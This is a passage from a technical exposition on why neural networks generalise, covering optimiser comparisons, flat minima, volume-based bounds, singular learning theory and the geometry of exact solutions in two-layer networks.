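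At similar training loss, Adam can generalise better or worse than SGD, depending on the task. In the experiments of Li, Wen and Lyu, Adam needed fewer examples than SGD to recover sparse weights but had a higher test error on low-rank matrices. For linear models, a smoothed variant of Muon reaches exactly the same weights as gradient descent, and therefore the same test error, at zero training loss. If Muon does better on new data at equal training loss, the advantage must come from something absent in that setting, such as nonlinear features, noise or unfinished training.

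Comparisons at equal training time confound generalisation with optimisation speed, because a faster optimiser also has a lower training loss. Separating the two matters less for a language model that sees each piece of text only once, because its loss on the next batch is a loss on new data. Faster optimisation therefore directly improves its predictions for text of the same kind.

### Flat minima

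Label noise, large steps and Adam's preconditioner all push training towards solutions that are flat in some sense. The best argument that flatness helps generalisation connects sensitivity to the weights with sensitivity to the inputs. For a network f(x) = g(Wx), where W contains the first-layer weights and u is the gradient of g, the derivative of the output with respect to W has length ‖u‖‖x‖, and the derivative with respect to the input has length at most ‖W‖‖u‖. At an exact fit, the trace of the Hessian is the sum of the squared lengths of the parameter gradients over all training outputs. A small trace therefore forces the output to change slowly with the input near the training examples, provided that W is not too large and the inputs are not too small.

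Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised the main objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets*. Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing any prediction. In the two-parameter network, likewise, sharpness grows without limit along the curve ab = 1 while the function stays the same. Sharpness at a single parameter setting therefore cannot determine test error.

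The objection still allows a weaker claim about training methods that move towards flat minimisers. Among the parameters with ab = w, which all represent the function f(x) = wx, the flattest have a² + b² = 2|w|, a value that depends only on the function. If training moves along the manifold until it reaches such parameters, a preference for flat parameters becomes a preference for certain functions. Label noise favours sparse weights in this way in the regression model of Li, Wang and Arora, where the preference is useful because the true weights are sparse.

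Large empirical comparisons disagree about whether sharpness predicts generalisation. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur et al., 2019) found that measures based on sharpness were among the best predictors of generalisation across more than 10,000 convolutional networks. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce et al., 2023) studied mainly transformers, using measures that are invariant to rescaling, and found that sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation. Sharpness mostly followed training settings such as the learning rate, which can help or hurt generalisation depending on the task. In several cases, sharper solutions did better on data from a different distribution.

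### The volume of good solutions

Another possibility is that most exact solutions already generalise well, so that the training method hardly matters. Suppose we draw parameter settings at random until one classifies all N training examples correctly, and let p be the probability that a single draw succeeds. A theorem by David McAllester bounds the average test error of such solutions by about

log(1/p)/N,

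plus smaller terms. With 1,000 examples and p = 10⁻⁴⁰, the main term is about 9%. Nobody could find such a solution by random sampling, but the bound would still apply to it.

This explanation also distinguishes true labels from random ones. With two classes, each parameter setting produces exactly one of the 2^N labellings of the training inputs, so the average of p over all labellings is 2^(−N). At that value, the main term of the bound is log 2, or about 69%, which is worse than guessing. The bound is useful only if randomly drawn parameters are much more likely to produce the true labels than a typical labelling.

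Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tried this procedure in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. On small training sets, networks found by random guessing had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD. This is strong evidence that gradient descent is not necessary for generalisation in that setting. The main difficulty is that p usually becomes far too small for random guessing well before a dataset reaches a realistic size. The volume argument also cannot explain why two optimisers that both fit the data exactly sometimes differ on new data.

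### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics, makes the volume argument more precise near the minimisers of the expected loss. For small ε, the volume of parameter settings whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum scales as ε^q, up to logarithmic factors. If the Morse-Bott property holds with k normal directions, then q = k/2. Points where the property fails can have a smaller q and therefore much more volume around them. In the simplest case, a direction along which the loss grows like the fourth power of distance adds ¼ to q instead of ½.

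Even a crossing of two smooth curves has an effect. When the target of the two-parameter network is 0, the loss is below ε where |ab| < s, with s = √(2ε). Within the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1, this region has area

4s(1 + log(1/s)).

The logarithm comes from the crossing at the origin. For s = 0.001, it makes the area about eight times as large as 4s.

Watanabe's theory shows that Bayesian learning, which weights parameter settings by how well they explain the data, concentrates around the minimisers with the smallest q. Under the theory's assumptions, the expected excess test loss is close to q/N for large N. In a regular model with d parameters, q is d/2, which would be very large for a neural network. If the true function needs only a few neurons, q can be much smaller, because the surplus neurons create degenerate directions. The theory therefore offers a reason why a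 large network might generalise like a small one, based on the same degenerate points that slow gradient flow.

The main difficulty with the Bayesian theory is that its theorems describe samples from a posterior distribution rather than the parameters that training reaches. They also keep the network fixed as N grows, whereas an overparameterised network has more parameters than equations. For a fixed training set with typical labels, the solution set is then a smooth manifold without singular points. Gradient flow stops at the first minimiser it reaches and does not spread out according to volume. Noise can make the parameters explore further, but its covariance generally varies over parameter space, so they need not settle into the Bayesian distribution.

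### When good solutions separate from bad ones

Luo, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks*, study the geometry of exact solutions at finite sample sizes. The labels are noiseless outputs of a two-layer network, and the trained network has at least as many neurons. Some exact solutions are perfect, meaning they reproduce the target function on every input, while others fit only the training set. The perfect solutions form several branches that do not depend on the training data. Each branch has a threshold sample size, above which every exact solution in some open region around the branch is perfect.

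They illustrate this with two exponential neurons,

f(x) = a₁e^(w₁·x) + a₂e^(w₂·x),

where x has two coordinates, so the network has six parameters. The target is a single such neuron. The network can represent it with one correct neuron while the other has an output weight of zero, or with two copies whose output weights add up to the right value.

| Perfect solutions | Dimension | Examples needed for separation | Morse-Bott property | Typical convergence nearby |
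|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron switched off | 2 | 4 | Holds almost everywhere | Linear |
| Two copies of one neuron | 1 | 5 | Fails everywhere | Slower than linear |

Both thresholds are below six, the number of parameters, so good solutions can separate from the others while the network is still overparameterised. The rank of J explains the first row. At a typical solution with one neuron switched off, changes to that neuron's incoming weights have no effect, and J has rank 4 once there are four suitable examples. The exact solutions nearby therefore form a set of dimension 6 − 4 = 2, the same dimension as the perfect branch, so no imperfect solutions lie nearby. A fifth example leaves the rank at 4 because its label already agrees with every solution on the branch.

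Cooper's theorem avoids this case by changing the labels slightly. With five typical labels, the solution set would have dimension 1 or be empty. Labels from a simple target function are among the exceptions that Sard's theorem allows, which is why the set of good solutions has extra dimension. Random labels would generally not have this structure.

The second row shows that the speed of convergence does not determine how well the solution generalises. When two neurons are copies of each other, J has rank at most 3, so its null space has at least three dimensions, although the branch is only one-dimensional. The PL inequality fails near these solutions and gradient flow approaches them slowly, but they still predict every new input correctly.

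The main limitation of the result is that it is local. It guarantees that gradient flow finds a perfect solution if it starts close enough to a separated branch, but it does not specify how close or explain why ordinary training would get there. It also requires noiseless labels and a target that the network can represent exactly. With noisy labels, a network that fits the training set exactly cannot also reproduce the target function, so the branches of perfect solutions are no longer among the exact fits. The activation function must be analytic and satisfy a condition on its power series, which excludes ReLU, as well as tanh unless its input is shifted by a suitable constant.
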